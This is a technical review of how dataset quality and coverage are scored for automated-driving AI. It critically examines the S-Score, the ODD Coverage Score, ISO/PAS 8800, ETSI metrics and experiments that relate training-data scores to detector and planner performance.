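The S-Score used by He and colleagues is a combined measure of how repetitive a dataset is. They calculate it from attribute forms that a vision-language model fills in and people correct, without using bounding boxes or other task-specific labels.

They first turn the forms into a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each image and each attribute value, such as "rain", is a point. An image of a pedestrian on a rainy night has links to "rain", "night" and "pedestrian". Other points represent the categories the values belong to.

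Software then calculates five indicators from the graph:

| Indicator | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | How many attributes two images share, as a fraction of all the attributes that either has, averaged over pairs of images | 0.3 |
| Degree centrality | How common each attribute is | 0.2 |
| Modularity | How clearly the graph divides into separate groups | 0.2 |
| Density | How many of the possible links exist | 0.1 |
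| Risk imbalance | How unevenly the images are spread over low, medium and high danger | 0.2 |

The danger levels come from the severity score on the form: 1 to 3 is low, 4 to 7 is medium, and 8 to 10 is high. He et al. chose the weights to penalise overlap between images most and density least, but users may change them to suit a task.

The raw indicators are hard to compare between datasets, so the method compares each dataset with a random baseline made from its own attributes. A program creates the same number of artificial images, drawing each attribute, such as weather or time of day, separately from the values in the dataset. Each condition is then about as common as in the original, but the combinations are random. A person checks for impossible combinations.

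The penalty for indicator $i$ is its relative difference from the baseline, and the score subtracts the weighted penalties from 1:

$$P_i = \frac{M_i - M_i^{\text{ref}}}{M_i^{\text{ref}} + \varepsilon}, \qquad S = 1 - \sum_i w_i P_i$$

$M_i$ is the indicator for the dataset, $M_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the same indicator for the baseline, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A higher score means less repetition, and the score has no upper limit.

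For example, a large dataset might have only two attributes per image, with half the images showing dry days and half showing rainy nights. Two randomly chosen images share either both attributes or neither, so their average Jaccard similarity is 0.5. In the baseline, which also contains dry nights and rainy days, a pair shares both attributes a quarter of the time (similarity 1), one attribute half the time (similarity 1/3), and none a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.417. The penalty for the two missing combinations is (0.5 − 0.417)/0.417, or 0.2, which lowers the S-Score by 0.06 when the penalty has a weight of 0.3.

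The S-Score cannot detect conditions that are missing from the whole dataset. If every image showed a dry day, every image in the baseline would too, and all the penalties would be zero. Under the paper's formulas, 10,000 copies of one photograph have an S-Score of exactly 1, while the four real datasets in the paper score between 0.30 and 0.46. The S-Score therefore needs to be used with a separate measure of coverage.

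Another problem is that the baseline approximately preserves how common each attribute is, how many links each image has and, because severity is on the form, how the images are spread over the danger levels. Degree centrality, density and risk imbalance depend on exactly these quantities, so their penalties should be close to zero for any dataset. But He and colleagues report a high risk penalty for the Argoverse 1 dataset, so their calculation must differ from the published description. Their description of modularity is also inconsistent, since they interpret a high value as a sign of diversity in one passage and of redundancy in another.

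### The S-Scores of four datasets

He and colleagues score nuScenes at 0.4617, KITTI at 0.3767, Cityscapes at 0.3752 and Argoverse 1 at 0.2982. The difference of 0.0015 between KITTI and Cityscapes is too small to mean much. In a separate check on 836 sampled Argoverse 1 images, removing six images with unique combinations of attributes lowered the score by 0.0020.

That sample scored 0.5585, above both nuScenes and the full Argoverse 1 dataset, which scored 0.2982. Thinning out video frames reduces repetition because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. But thinning this one dataset raised its score by 0.26, more than the 0.16 gap between the best and worst of the four datasets. A ranking by S-Score may therefore partly reflect how many frames per second each dataset's makers kept.

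Different weights would also produce different rankings, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test how stable the order is.

### Whether a higher S-Score means more useful data

To test the score, He and colleagues trained standard models on a tenth of each dataset's training images and on larger shares. They expected accuracy to rise faster on less repetitive data. Their measure, utility, is the relative gain in accuracy per added tenth of the data. For the full set it is

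$$u = \frac{m(100) - m(10)}{9\,m(10)}$$

where $m(10)$ and $m(100)$ are the model's results with 10 and 100 percent of the data. (The formula printed in the paper has a different divisor, but most of the published values fit this one.) On KITTI, the average precision of the detector YOLOv11n rose from 0.356 to 0.625, a gain of 76 percent, or 0.084 for each of the nine added tenths.

The following table gives the utilities recalculated from the published accuracies. For stereo matching, which estimates depth from two camera images, a gain is a fall in the error rate.

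| Task and model | nuScenes | KITTI | Cityscapes | Argoverse 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, YOLOv11n | 0.127 | 0.084 | 0.072 | 0.004 |
| Object detection, SwinV2-tiny | – | 0.059 | 0.046 | 0.016 |
| Segmentation, DeepLabv3 | – | 0.064 | −0.0004 | – |
| 3D detection, PointPillars | 0.201 | 0.004 | – | – |
| Stereo matching, PSMNet | – | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.052 |

The columns are ordered from highest to lowest S-Score, so with a perfect match the numbers would fall across every row. They fall in every row except the last. LaneGCN, a motion-forecasting model, was trained only on Argoverse 1, so it adds nothing to the comparison.

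The row for segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel, differs from the published one because the paper's utility column for DeepLabv3 repeats the YOLOv11n values (0.072 for Cityscapes and 0.084 for KITTI), apparently through a copying error. Those values do not match the accuracies listed beside them. On Cityscapes, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 78.75 percent with 297 images and 78.44 percent with 2,976, so ten times as much data brought no improvement. Such a high result from 297 images suggests that the network had already learned most of the task before the experiment. On KITTI, the overlap rose from 19.82 percent with 18 images to 31.19 percent with 180. KITTI still scores higher than Cityscapes, but the two scores are hard to compare because the Cityscapes model had nothing left to gain, while the KITTI model began with only 18 images.

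In stereo matching, the most repetitive dataset brought the largest gain. He and colleagues explain that this task benefits from repeated exposure to similar shapes and layouts, and they count the result as support for the S-Score. That may be true, but they offer the explanation after seeing the result. If fast improvement on either varied or repetitive data supports the score, the test could not have counted against it. To make the explanation testable, they would have to state beforehand which tasks benefit from repetition. The published stereo result for KITTI, 0.027, also appears to be wrong. The corrected value, 0.038, puts KITTI above Cityscapes, so the stereo ranking is no longer the exact reverse of the S-Score ranking.

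Only YOLOv11n was tested on all four datasets. A random ordering would match a given ranking 1 time in 24, or 1 time in 12 if KITTI and Cityscapes count as tied. The other tasks add little independent evidence because they reuse the same datasets, so any peculiarity of those datasets affects every row.

The perfect match for YOLOv11n also depends on how the gain is measured. Dividing by the starting accuracy favours datasets on which the model starts with low accuracy. In absolute average precision, KITTI gained more than nuScenes (0.269 against 0.251), which swaps the top two. With F1, which the paper lists among its metrics, the relative gains were 58 percent for Cityscapes, 54 percent for nuScenes and 39 percent for KITTI, so Cityscapes, third by S-Score, comes first. Argoverse 1 comes last on every measure, so there is better evidence that the S-Score identified one very repetitive dataset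 than that it ranked the other three correctly.

Size is another possible cause of the differences. He and colleagues describe the training budget as equal, but the full training sets for YOLOv11n ranged from 2,976 images for Cityscapes to 39,515 for Argoverse 1. Additional images usually improve a model less once it has many, so the largest set would probably show the smallest gain even if it were no more repetitive than the others. For Argoverse 1, the smallest training set was also 2.4 percent of the full one instead of 10 percent. Size cannot explain all the differences, because nuScenes had the second-largest set but the highest utility.

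He and colleagues also ranked the datasets with a simpler measure based on CLIP, a network that converts images into lists of numbers so that similar images have similar lists. They selected a limited number of images to represent each dataset and measured how far the remaining images were from the nearest selected one. This coverage radius ranked the datasets in the same order as the S-Score, except that Cityscapes and KITTI, which were nearly tied, swapped places. Two other measures based on CLIP also ranked nuScenes first but ordered the rest differently.

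He and colleagues object to CLIP because it responds to overall appearance. In one sequence of 34 images, CLIP kept a single image, while a filter based on shared attributes kept two others that differed in lane markings and moving vehicles. This example does not show which selection trains a better model.

A much larger test of this kind would still measure accuracy gained per added image, which is relevant to the cost of training. None of the models drove a vehicle, and a model that improves faster is not necessarily safer once trained. For YOLOv11n, KITTI had a lower utility than nuScenes but a higher final average precision, although the two datasets have different object classes.

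### The ODD Coverage Score

*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents another combined score, which rates software that generates test scenarios, although its name suggests a measure of datasets. A reviewer rates a generator from 0.1 to 1 on each of six criteria and averages the ratings with equal weights. The criteria are the types of road, the presence of pedestrians and cyclists, the complexity of road layouts, the complexity of interactions, how precisely users can control the output, and the variety of regional traffic rules.

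Each part has its own scoring rule. For roads, the reviewer counts how many of eight road types, including motorways, mountain roads and construction zones, the generator covers. For interactions, scenes with three or fewer road users moving in simple ways score 0.1, while scenes with at least twelve road users and varied and rare behaviour score 1. For regional rules, a generator scores 0.75 if it covers two countries with validated data, one with left-hand traffic and one with right-hand traffic.

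| Generator | Roads | Pedestrians and cyclists | Layouts | Interactions | Control | Regions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA-1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 71% |
| Text2Scenario | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 71% |
| TrafficComposer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 58% |
| Genesis | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 46% |
| SEAL | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 43% |
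| TrafficGEN | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 27% |

The averages here are recalculated from the component scores. The survey prints 59 percent for TrafficComposer, 44 for Genesis and 40 for SEAL, which puts them in the same order. Genesis ranks above SEAL only because of its high score for regions, which it gets from training on data recorded in Boston and Singapore. Without that component, SEAL would score 50 percent and Genesis 40.

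None of the six parts measures weather or light, although both are central to most descriptions of an ODD, so a generator that produced only scenes set on sunny afternoons could still score 100 percent. The score for control describes a feature of the software and has no equivalent in a finished dataset. Text2Scenario, which turns written descriptions into simulator scripts, can produce many kinds of scenario, but a user could ask it for a thousand similar motorway scenes. The resulting test suite would have poor coverage, but the generator's score would remain 71 percent.

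Zhou and colleagues warn against treating the score as a verified stand-in for safety in closed-loop tests. They suggest comparing several generators in the same simulator on the same tasks to see whether higher-scoring generators reveal more collisions or traffic violations. Until someone does this, the score is useful mainly as a checklist for comparing software.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks a developer to show

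ISO/PAS 8800 organises its data requirements around a life cycle rather than a combined score. Developers analyse how faults in the data could cause harm, write requirements for the dataset, and then design, build, verify, validate and maintain it. For a stop-sign detector, they might identify missing fog images as a danger and would then specify which fog images the dataset needs.

Abbaspour and colleagues explain that verification checks whether a dataset meets its written requirements, while validation separately checks whether it suits its intended use. For example, a dataset of 10,000 labelled motorway images could pass verification against a requirement for 10,000 labelled images but fail validation if its intended use is a shuttle bus in a town.

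The specification sets no detailed requirements for what makes the remaining risk acceptably low. ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for such requirements. Developers instead build a safety argument for their own project. The specification has sections on designing metrics and thresholds and on the role of numerical targets, but a developer who wants to use 95 percent coverage as a pass mark has to justify that number for the vehicle in question.

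Abbaspour and colleagues give examples of such project requirements. The real-world test set must have at least 2,200 frames. The training and validation sets for segmentation must have at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. Labelled pedestrians must be no more than 70 percent hidden. A dataset with 11,000 images, of which 9,500 are annotated, fails the second requirement.

These are minimum thresholds of the kind described above, and a program can easily check them. But they are the engineers' own illustrations, and the paper has no calculation to show that 10,000 images are enough. A dataset recorded on one street in one afternoon could meet all three. The limit on hidden pedestrians could make vehicles less safe if developers met it by removing the hardest cases, since vehicles will still encounter people who are 80 percent hidden by parked cars. Each number therefore needs a justification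 based on road conditions and the failures the developer wants to prevent.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can issue before a full international standard is ready. ISO lists the 2024 edition as published and due for revision. Its planned successor is a series of standards. The first, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, will define the terms and concepts, and ISO registered it as a new project on 7 October 2026. ISO has also registered a second part, which is to contain general requirements for any AI technology.

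Work on measurement is at an equally early stage. In June 2026, ISO began work on two technical reports, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and another on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive examples. ISO technical reports provide information and do not set requirements, so manufacturers will not be able to pass or fail either one.

### General standards for data quality

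Other standards cover data for AI of every kind. *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML). Data quality measures*, the British edition of ISO/IEC 5259 part 2, sets out a data quality model, quality measures and guidance on reporting them. *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML). Data quality process framework*, BSI's edition of part 4, describes how an organisation can manage data quality, including the labelling of training data. Both apply to organisations of any type or size. They can help a carmaker measure and report data quality consistently, but the carmaker still has to decide which weather conditions a dataset must contain and how many examples of each are enough.

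ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, published *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* in May 2026. The report gives formulas for 18 metrics, including completeness, accuracy, coverage, traceability, label quality and two kinds of bias. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group behind the ETSI report also built an open-source tool to score any dataset on all 18.

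ETSI's coverage formula divides the number of categories present by the number required. It has no minimum count, so one snowy image is enough to cover snow. In one of ETSI's two case studies, a set of American census records scored 100 percent for coverage of race because all five categories appeared at least once. The other case study used simulated sensor data from aircraft engines, so neither involved driving.

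The label quality score is the share of checked labels that match an expert's. ETSI illustrates it with ten boxes from an automated-driving dataset. A label is correct if its class is right and its box overlaps the expert's by at least 0.9, measured as intersection over union. Two boxes have the wrong class and a third has an overlap of 0.88, so the score is 70 percent. In the KITTI work described earlier, Penquitt and colleagues counted a box as misplaced only if the overlap was 0.5 or less. Under their rules, the same ten labels would score 80 percent.

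The limit of 0.9 is very strict for narrow objects. A pedestrian's box 20 pixels wide fails if it is shifted sideways by just over one pixel. The formula also starts from existing labels, so it does not count unlabelled objects, which are the most common type of error in KITTI.

Integrity, one of the 18 metrics, is itself a combined score. In the version ETSI applies to the engine data, it is the equally weighted average of completeness, accuracy and consistency. All three were 100 percent, so the example does not show how a weak result would affect the average. A dataset that scored 100 percent for completeness and accuracy but 40 percent for consistency would get 80 percent for integrity, which could hide a serious lack of consistency.

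ETSI does not combine all 18 metrics into one number. It recommends that each field choose its own weights and thresholds, giving high weight to reliability, timeliness and accuracy for industrial data, and to bias and privacy for data about people. Driving data belong to both groups because street images contain accurate positions and recognisable faces. The ETSI report is not binding and has no pass mark for a whole dataset. ETSI proposes to develop standard test methods and to turn the definitions into a technical specification, which could contain requirements.

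### What approval authorities and governments ask for

Authorities that approve automated vehicles assess both the vehicle and the evidence for its safety, which can include a dataset score. Under the United Nations regulation adopted in June 2026, the manufacturer must present a safety case. If that case relies on simulated tests, the assessor has reason to ask where the scenarios came from and what they leave out, which a coverage score of 100 percent would show only in part.

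The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, takes a similar approach but includes an indicative target of no more than $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. At an average speed of 50 km/h, the target equals one death per 500 million kilometres. It applies to the vehicle in service, and converting it into a required coverage or label accuracy would require a model of how faults in the data lead to crashes.

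The EU's AI Act sets general duties for the quality of training and test data. The *Data and data governance guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists ISO/IEC 5259 among the relevant technical references for those duties. The guideline is not legally binding, and the Act leaves most requirements for AI in type-approved vehicles to the EU's vehicle legislation. A carmaker therefore cannot assume that following the guideline satisfies the rules for approving a vehicle.

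SUNRISE, a European research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, developed a framework for the steps between a scenario database and a safety case. Testers using it select scenarios from several databases, run them in simulation or on a track, and assess the results and the coverage. Manufacturers and authorities can adopt the framework, but it has no legal force of its own.

China is still working towards new standards for driving data. Yicai's *中国信通院葛雨明：自动驾驶研发对极端场景工况等高质量数据存在更大诉求* (2026) reports that Ge Yuming, an official at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told a conference in July that developers now need high-quality data on extreme situations more than they need volume. Ge called for faster work on standards for the use, exchange, security and quality evaluation of data from connected vehicles. He also wants companies to use more recordings from roadside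 sensors and more synthetic data for bad weather and dangerous behaviour. Any quality standard would have to cover both sources, because a roadside camera films traffic from above and from a fixed position, and a generated snowstorm may differ from a real one in ways that a "snow" tag does not record.

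## How well scores of training data predict the trained model

A score for training data is useful for safety if models trained on higher-scoring data drive more safely. To test this, researchers need several training sets that differ in score but not in size. They must train the same model in the same way on each set, and repeat each run because a network's results vary with its random starting weights. They should then measure safety, such as by counting collisions in a closed-loop test, using recordings from places or dates other than those in the training data. Few experiments meet all these conditions. In the test of the S-Score, for example, the datasets differed in size as well as score, and no model was tested by having it drive.

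Predictions also differ in scope. A score may predict whether a model will handle a particular scene, how well it will perform in a condition such as rain, or which of two datasets will produce the better model. A vehicle that hands over control when it cannot handle a scene needs predictions for single scenes. A developer deciding what data to record next needs predictions for conditions or whole datasets.

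### A competence score for single scenes

Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, propose a score for how well the training data prepared a planner for the scene in front of it. Software turns each recorded moment into a graph of lanes, crossings and road users. It then searches the graph for nine patterns, such as a straight road, an intersection ahead or a vehicle driving behind. Two scenes are of the same type if they contain the same patterns. The score is coverage times one minus complexity:

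$$\text{Competence}(s) = \frac{\min(n,\,c(s))}{n}\,\big(1 - \text{Complexity}(s)\big)$$

Here $c(s)$ is the number of training scenes of the same type as scene $s$, and $n$ is the number of such scenes considered enough. Complexity is the average of three quantities, each scaled from 0 to 1: the variety of things in the scene, the number of obstacles such as traffic cones, and the demands of other road users, which grow as those users come closer and as the ego vehicle goes faster. With $n = 2{,}000$, a scene whose type appears 1,000 times in the training data and whose complexity is 0.2 has a competence of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

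The test used nuPlan, a public dataset with recordings from several cities. The researchers computed coverage from 179,144 scenes in Singapore, trained a planner on the Singapore data, and compared the paths it planned in Boston with the paths human drivers took there.

| Error measure | Correlation with competence | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of paths ending more than 2 metres from the driver's | −0.103 | 0.0012 |
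| Average distance from the driver's path | −0.092 | 0.0035 |
| Distance at the end of the path | −0.087 | 0.0059 |
| Distance at the end, adjusted for the planner's confidence | −0.090 | 0.0046 |

The errors were smaller where competence was higher, as the researchers expected, but only slightly. Squaring the correlations shows that competence explains about 1 percent of the variation in error. The low p-values make pure chance an unlikely cause, but they do not make the link useful. (The p-values match a sample of about 1,000 test scenes, although the Boston data contain 72,480.) If competence and error are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.1, and one scene's competence is a standard deviation above another's, the planner has only a 53 percent chance of making the smaller error in the scene with the higher competence.

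Braat and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that low competence means the planner's output is unpredictable, but it may still be right. In one low-competence scene, the planner correctly stayed still behind a stationary vehicle. The second is that the graphs and the nine patterns may leave out things that affect performance. The share of paths ending more than 2 metres off rose with competence over the lower part of the scale.

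The patterns omit an important detail, which is the side of the road that traffic uses. Traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston, so the planner learned to turn right across oncoming traffic but had to turn left across it in the test. The pattern "ego vehicle crosses intersection" is the same in both cities, so the score counts thousands of Singapore intersections as matches for a Boston intersection even though they are its mirror image. Mirroring the Singapore recordings before training would show how much this mattered.

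The small remaining correlation may come from the ego vehicle's speed rather than from coverage. Complexity rises with speed, and so does the distance by which a planned path can miss, because a faster car travels further in the same time. Braat and colleagues report correlations only for the product of complexity and coverage.

A score that predicts results this weakly for single scenes could still predict average performance, because chance differences between scenes largely cancel out over thousands of them. The experiment used only one training set, so it cannot show whether this score does. It also did not test the planner by having it drive.

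### Combinations missing from the training data

Set difference combinatorial coverage compares two datasets directly, without a list of everything that could occur. It is the share of value combinations in the test data that are absent from the training data:

$$\text{SDCC} = \frac{|V_{\text{test}} \setminus V_{\text{train}}|}{|V_{\text{test}}|}$$

$V_{\text{test}}$ and $V_{\text{train}}$ are the sets of combinations that occur in the test and training data. If a test set contains 200 different pairs of values and the training set lacks 10 of them, the score is 0.05, where lower is better.

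The best-known evidence that the measure tracks errors comes from the experiment with rotated handwritten digits mentioned earlier, not from driving. Cody and colleagues trained the network on 9,000 upright digits and described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dense the writing is, and where a second network places the image on a map of similar images.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Share of test pairs absent from training data | Share of training pairs absent from test data |
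|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 15° | 95% | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 30° | 75% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 45° | 44% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 60° | 27% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 75° | 20% | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 17% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

The share of test pairs absent from the training data is the natural measure of what a model has not seen, but it stays between 0.05 and 0.10 while accuracy falls from 95 to 17 percent. Cody and colleagues base their claim of a correlation on the reverse share, the share of training pairs absent from the test data, which rises steadily. A high reverse share is a strange warning sign for driving, because a test set of only sunny motorways would lack many pairs that a varied training set contains. Its reverse share would be high even if the model drove there without difficulty.

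The measure was better at identifying difficult images. Each image has six pairs of values, and Cody and colleagues call it uncovered if the training data lack at least one of them. Among digits rotated by 45 degrees, the network classified 18 percent of uncovered images and 49 percent of covered images correctly. At 90 degrees, it classified only 21 percent of covered images correctly, so coverage did not ensure accuracy. An analyst must also know which digit an image shows before checking whether it is covered. A vehicle could not make the equivalent check for a pedestrian it had failed to detect.

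Cody and colleagues also compared two training sets, one with 9,000 digits rotated by 15 degrees and one with 12,000 digits rotated by 0, 15 or 30 degrees. On test digits rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the network trained on the more varied set classified about 85 percent correctly, and the other network 73 percent. But the varied set was also a third larger and included one of the test angles. The share of test pairs absent from training was nearly the same for both sets, at 0.070 and 0.078, so this measure would have predicted little difference in accuracy.

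Using only uncovered images to adapt the original network to strongly rotated digits did not improve its accuracy either. Mixing 50 or 100 such images into a random sample gave a worse result than the random sample alone. Sampling more widely from the regions of the map where uncovered images occurred did help. For a driving dataset, this suggests recording ordinary traffic around an unusual condition as well as the condition itself, but these experiments did not test that.

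Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, looked for the same pattern in six small datasets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They calculated the reverse share separately for the items a model had classified correctly and those it had misclassified. The two shares differed in almost every case.

Group size alone could produce that difference. Each test set contained about 36 wines, and one type of model got about 31 right and 5 wrong. Five wines contain fewer combinations than 31 do, so they will lack more of the training combinations whatever caused the errors. The only near-zero difference came from a model that was right 48 percent of the time, so its two groups were almost equal in size. The study is therefore weak evidence that missing combinations lead to errors. Cody and Freeman also found that results depended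 heavily on the dataset, even after they transformed the data to separate the classes more clearly.

Coverage has a weaker record as a guide to which data to label. In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* by Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023), a method that combined coverage with the model's uncertainty had the best result in six comparisons, while an established method that picks the items on which several models disagree was best in seven. None of the six datasets involved driving.

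### Damaged and repaired labels

To measure how label quality affects a detector, researchers can move or delete some of the training labels, keep the images the same and the test labels clean, and train the same detector on each version. *Quantifying the Effects of Ground Truth Annotation Quality on Object Detection* (Agnew, Eising and colleagues, 2023) examines how inaccurate boxes and outlines affect detectors. A follow-up, *Annotation quality versus quantity for object detection*, compares improving annotations with adding more. Artificial errors let researchers control the amount of error, but they can affect a detector differently from real mistakes, which often follow a pattern, like the lidar timing errors described earlier.

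Repairing real errors avoids that problem but makes the result harder to judge, since a detector tends to do best on labels like those it learned from, as Penquitt and colleagues found with KITTI. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) reports that two pedestrian detectors improved after researchers removed errors from their training labels, even when the detectors were scored against the original test labels. That test should have favoured detectors trained on the original labels, so the improvement is good evidence that the repairs helped. Placing the boxes more accurately also helped, but less than removing errors did.

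Testing on a third set of labels makes the comparison fairer. *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025) repairs the labels of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and tests detectors on a separate, carefully annotated version. With the repaired labels, the average precision of Faster R-CNN rose from 0.343 to 0.354, and that of a related detector from 0.349 to 0.363. Faster R-CNN gained more on small objects, rising from 0.196 to 0.212.

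These gains of one or two points may not carry over to driving data, which can have fewer errors to repair. An automatic check in *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) flagged 2.8 percent of COCO's labels for review but 0.4 percent of those in a Waymo dataset. All these experiments measured detection accuracy, and none connected a detector trained on the repaired labels to a planner to see whether the vehicle had fewer collisions.

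### Training on difficult scenes

In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022), Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues at Waymo scored scenes by difficulty, trained planners on easy, hard or mixed selections, and measured the planners' collisions. The difficulty score came from a network trained on simulations that Waymo had already run to test other planners. The network learned to predict, from a ten-second recording, whether those planners would cause a collision or near miss. Its training data contained 5,600 scenes where a planner had caused one in simulation and 80,000 where none had.

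The researchers then scored more than 5 million recordings made at least six months later and divided them into tenths by difficulty. They trained each kind of planner ten times and tested it in closed-loop simulation on 20,000 randomly chosen later scenes. In the table, a failure is a collision or leaving the road or planned route. Progress is relative to the human driver or system that made the recording.

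| Training data | Collisions | Any failure | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| A tenth, with hard scenes weighted more | 1.17% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| A tenth, with weight moving to hard scenes during training | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

The planners trained on the easiest scenes collided almost three times as often as those trained on a random tenth, which is clear evidence that the score identifies data with little value for safety. The benefit of favouring hard scenes is smaller and less certain. With the schedule that moves gradually to hard scenes, collisions fell from 1.50 to 1.25 percent, a drop of about two and a half times its standard error. Training on the hardest tenth reduced failures of all kinds only from 3.28 to 3.10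 percent, which could easily be chance.

Training sets with a higher average difficulty did not always produce better planners. Planners trained only on the hardest tenth of the data made less progress. On easy scenes, they did no better than planners trained on a random tenth, or did worse, and they left the road or the route particularly often. The hardest tenth would have come first in a ranking by average difficulty, but planners trained on it failed more often than planners trained on the set whose weights changed during training.

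The score also predicted how performance varied with the difficulty of the test scenes. Bronstein and colleagues found that collision rates rose from the easy groups of scenes to the hard ones, although the planners they tested were very different from those used to produce the score. The evidence comes from one training method and one company's recordings. Waymo could compute the score only because it had a large archive of simulated failures, so the score reflects how earlier planners behaved as well as what the dataset contains.

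### The same number of clips, chosen in different ways

More recent evidence comes from Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*. Researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA and two universities started with 1,000 random ten-second clips, added the same number of further clips by five different rules, and trained the same end-to-end model on each result. The rules were:

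- random choice
- uncertainty, which picks the clips where the starting model is least sure which path to take
- diversity, which repeatedly picks the clip least like those already chosen, according to the model's internal features
- Chameleon, which assigns a share of the clips to each city according to how the cities' features relate
- MOSAIC, the researchers' own method, which predicts how much each city's clips will help

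The outcome is EPDMS, a score from 0 to 100 for compliance with driving rules. It multiplies four scores, for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights, by a weighted average of five others, including progress and comfort. The test is not fully closed-loop, because a simulator follows the planned path for a short time and the model does not replan as the scene unfolds. However, Dimlioglu and colleagues cite evidence that EPDMS correlates strongly with closed-loop results.

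| Clips added | Random | Uncertainty | Diversity | Chameleon | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 72.8 | 70.8 | 76.3 | 73.0 | 77.4 |
| 1,000 | 75.8 | 71.1 | 80.5 | 79.1 | 81.7 |
| 4,000 | 80.4 | 73.5 | 83.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| 8,000 | 82.3 | 75.6 | 84.5 | 84.4 | 85.0 |

Training on 1,000 clips selected for diversity worked as well as training on 4,000 random ones. This is the best support so far for the idea that broader coverage of driving conditions produces a better planner. However, the researchers measured coverage of a network's features, not of ODD tags. They did not compute a tag-based score for any of the five selections, so nobody knows whether such a score would have ranked them correctly.

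Choosing clips by uncertainty did worse than choosing them at random at every size. Adding 2,000 clips chosen by uncertainty lowered the model's score from 72.0 to 69.9. The chosen clips may have been repetitive, because the method ranks all the clips once and takes the top of the list, even if those are near-copies of one confusing scene. As in the search for rare vehicles described earlier, a clip's difficulty for a model is evidently not the same as its value as training data.

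Most of MOSAIC's advantage over random choice came from staying on the drivable area. With 4,000 added clips, MOSAIC scored 93.6 on that rule and random choice scored 90.5, while their scores for avoiding at-fault collisions were 97.0 and 96.3. Diversity, the second-best method by total score, did slightly better than MOSAIC on collisions, at 97.1.

The choice of rule mattered less when the researchers repeated the experiment with a pool from which others had already removed trivial driving. After 1,600 added clips, the best and worst rules were 2.4 points apart, compared with 10.8 points after 4,000 clips from the unfiltered pool. The test scenes had gone through the same kind of filtering, which probably favoured any rule that avoids trivial driving. The margins of error are also incomplete. The researchers trained each model two or three times but drew the random clips from a single shuffle,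 so an unlucky draw would have affected every random result.

MOSAIC makes a numerical forecast, which the researchers could check. They first trained the model briefly with two small additions from each city, then fitted a curve to the improvement:

$$\Delta U_i(n) = a_i\left(1 - e^{-n/\tau_i}\right)$$

$\Delta U_i(n)$ is the expected gain in EPDMS from $n$ clips of city $i$. The largest possible gain is $a_i$, and $\tau_i$ determines how quickly the gain levels off. In the unfiltered pool, clips from Boston and Singapore helped most at first, those from Pittsburgh helped more steadily, and those from Las Vegas helped least. MOSAIC always adds the next clip from the city with the highest expected gain. Adding up the gains for all the cities gives a forecast for the whole training set. For the filtered pool, the forecasts and results were:

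| Clips added | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast EPDMS | 86.2 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| Actual EPDMS | 86.3 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 89.1 | 90.2 | 90.3 |

The paper describes the overestimate as up to 1 point, but it is 1.5 at 800 clips. MOSAIC's lead over the next best rule at that size was 0.6, so forecasts like these could not reliably separate the better methods, though they were accurate enough to show which city to draw from next. A developer could not have obtained them from the dataset alone, because they required training runs. The test clips came from the same collection of cities, so the results do not show how the models would drive elsewhere.

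### Forecasts from the amount of data

The simplest score for a dataset is its size. Researchers have found that a model's error often falls with the amount of data $x$ along a curve called a scaling law, for example

$$y = \beta x^{c} + \epsilon_\infty$$

where $y$ is the error, $c$ is negative, and $\epsilon_\infty$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If such a curve is reliable, a developer can fit it to small experiments and estimate the benefit of more recording.

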